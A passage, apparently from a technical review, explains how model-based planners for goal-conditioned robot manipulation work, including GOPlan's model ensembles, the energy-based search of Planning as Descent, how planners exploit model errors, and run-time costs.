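PLDM could also perform a task that cannot be specified as a goal for a goal-conditioned policy. When Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the cost, the agent ran away from a pursuer without further training, and it escaped more effectively than HILP. But all of these experiments involved simple navigation, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the results apply to physical robots.

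### Plans that exploit errors in the model

A planner that picks the plan with the best predicted outcome tends to pick one that the model overrates. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans, each of which would leave the block 20 centimetres short of the goal. If the model's predictions have independent random errors of about 5 centimetres, the plan that looks best will typically appear to fall only 4 centimetres short. Searching more widely makes this worse, because a larger set of plans is more likely to include one with a large error in its favour. The same happens when a policy chooses the action with the highest estimated value.

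*GOPlan* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by training several dynamics models on the same data. Their predictions tend to be similar where the data has plenty of examples and to differ elsewhere. *GOPlan* uses the models to simulate trajectories to goals from the same recording or from other recordings, discards any in which the predictions differ too much at a single step, and trains a policy on the rest. All the versions with two or more models did better than the version with one, which could not detect unreliable predictions. But similar predictions can still be wrong, since all the models may extend the same wrong pattern.

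GOPlan can also plan while the robot is running. In tests where a simulated arm had to push or lift objects, including to places outside the training region, GOPlan with this planning earned nearly 20% more reward on average than WGCSL, the weighted cloning method. Its results also varied less between familiar and new goals than GOAT's.

### Searching with an energy function

*Planning as Descent* avoids predicting one step at a time. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2025), in *Planning as Descent*, train an energy function, a network that gives a complete plan a low score if it looks realistic and reaches the goal. Planning means changing the plan to lower its energy:

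z ← p(z − η ∇E(z))

Here z is the plan, a list of encoded future states, E is its energy, ∇E is the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and η is the step size. The small network p moves the result back towards realistic states.

In training, the program adds noise to the future part of a recording and trains the networks to restore it, given the past and a later state as the goal. When the robot is running, the program starts with 768 plans made of pure noise, each with a different target time for reaching the goal. It improves each plan twice, keeps the five with the lowest energy, and picks one of them at random, favoring those with earlier target times. A separate network computes the action that leads to the plan's first state. After the robot takes that action, the program repeats the process.

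On OGBench's one-block task, the method succeeded 95% of the time after training on clean demonstrations, compared with 68% for GCIQL and 6% for GCBC. After training on noisy recordings, it succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 99% for GCIQL. The older methods' scores come from the original benchmark, which trained them for five times as many updates. Successful attempts averaged 63 steps with the noisy recordings and 78 with the clean demonstrations.

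The method depends heavily on frequent replanning. The score of the version trained on clean demonstrations fell from 95% to 64% when it carried out four actions from each plan, and to 10% when it carried out 16. The version trained on noisy recordings still scored 90% with four actions. Those recordings covered more situations, which probably helped the planner when the arm went off course.

Vélez García and colleagues argue that avoiding step-by-step prediction also avoids exploiting model errors, but their results suggest that a search can exploit an energy function too. Without the network p, success with noisy recordings fell from 98% to 50%, and they say that following the energy alone can produce codes that match no real state.

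Like a clone, the energy function trains on pairs in which the state and goal come from the same recording. A plan from the left edge to the shelf would therefore be new to it. The network might still give the plan a low energy because both halves look realistic, but its training does not ensure this. The experiments involved moving only one block, in simulation, and did not test whether the method could join recordings to reach a goal that never appears in the same recording as the start.

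### The cost of searching while the robot runs

*Planning as Descent* takes about 100 milliseconds to choose each action, so it can make about ten decisions per second. Testing PLDM took about 100 times as long as testing the methods that use a trained policy. On a graphics card, GOPlan's planner made 30 decisions per second, while its policy made 500.

GOPlan's policy is fast because the search happens during training. After learning from the imagined trajectories, the policy performed about as well as the original policy did with planning at run time. TD-Aug similarly uses a learned model to supply missing training examples. Both methods give the robot a fast, direct mapping from state and goal to action, but that mapping now also depends on the model. If the model predicts that the block will pass through the side of the shelf, and the error goes undetected, the policy will learn to push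 the block into the side of the shelf.
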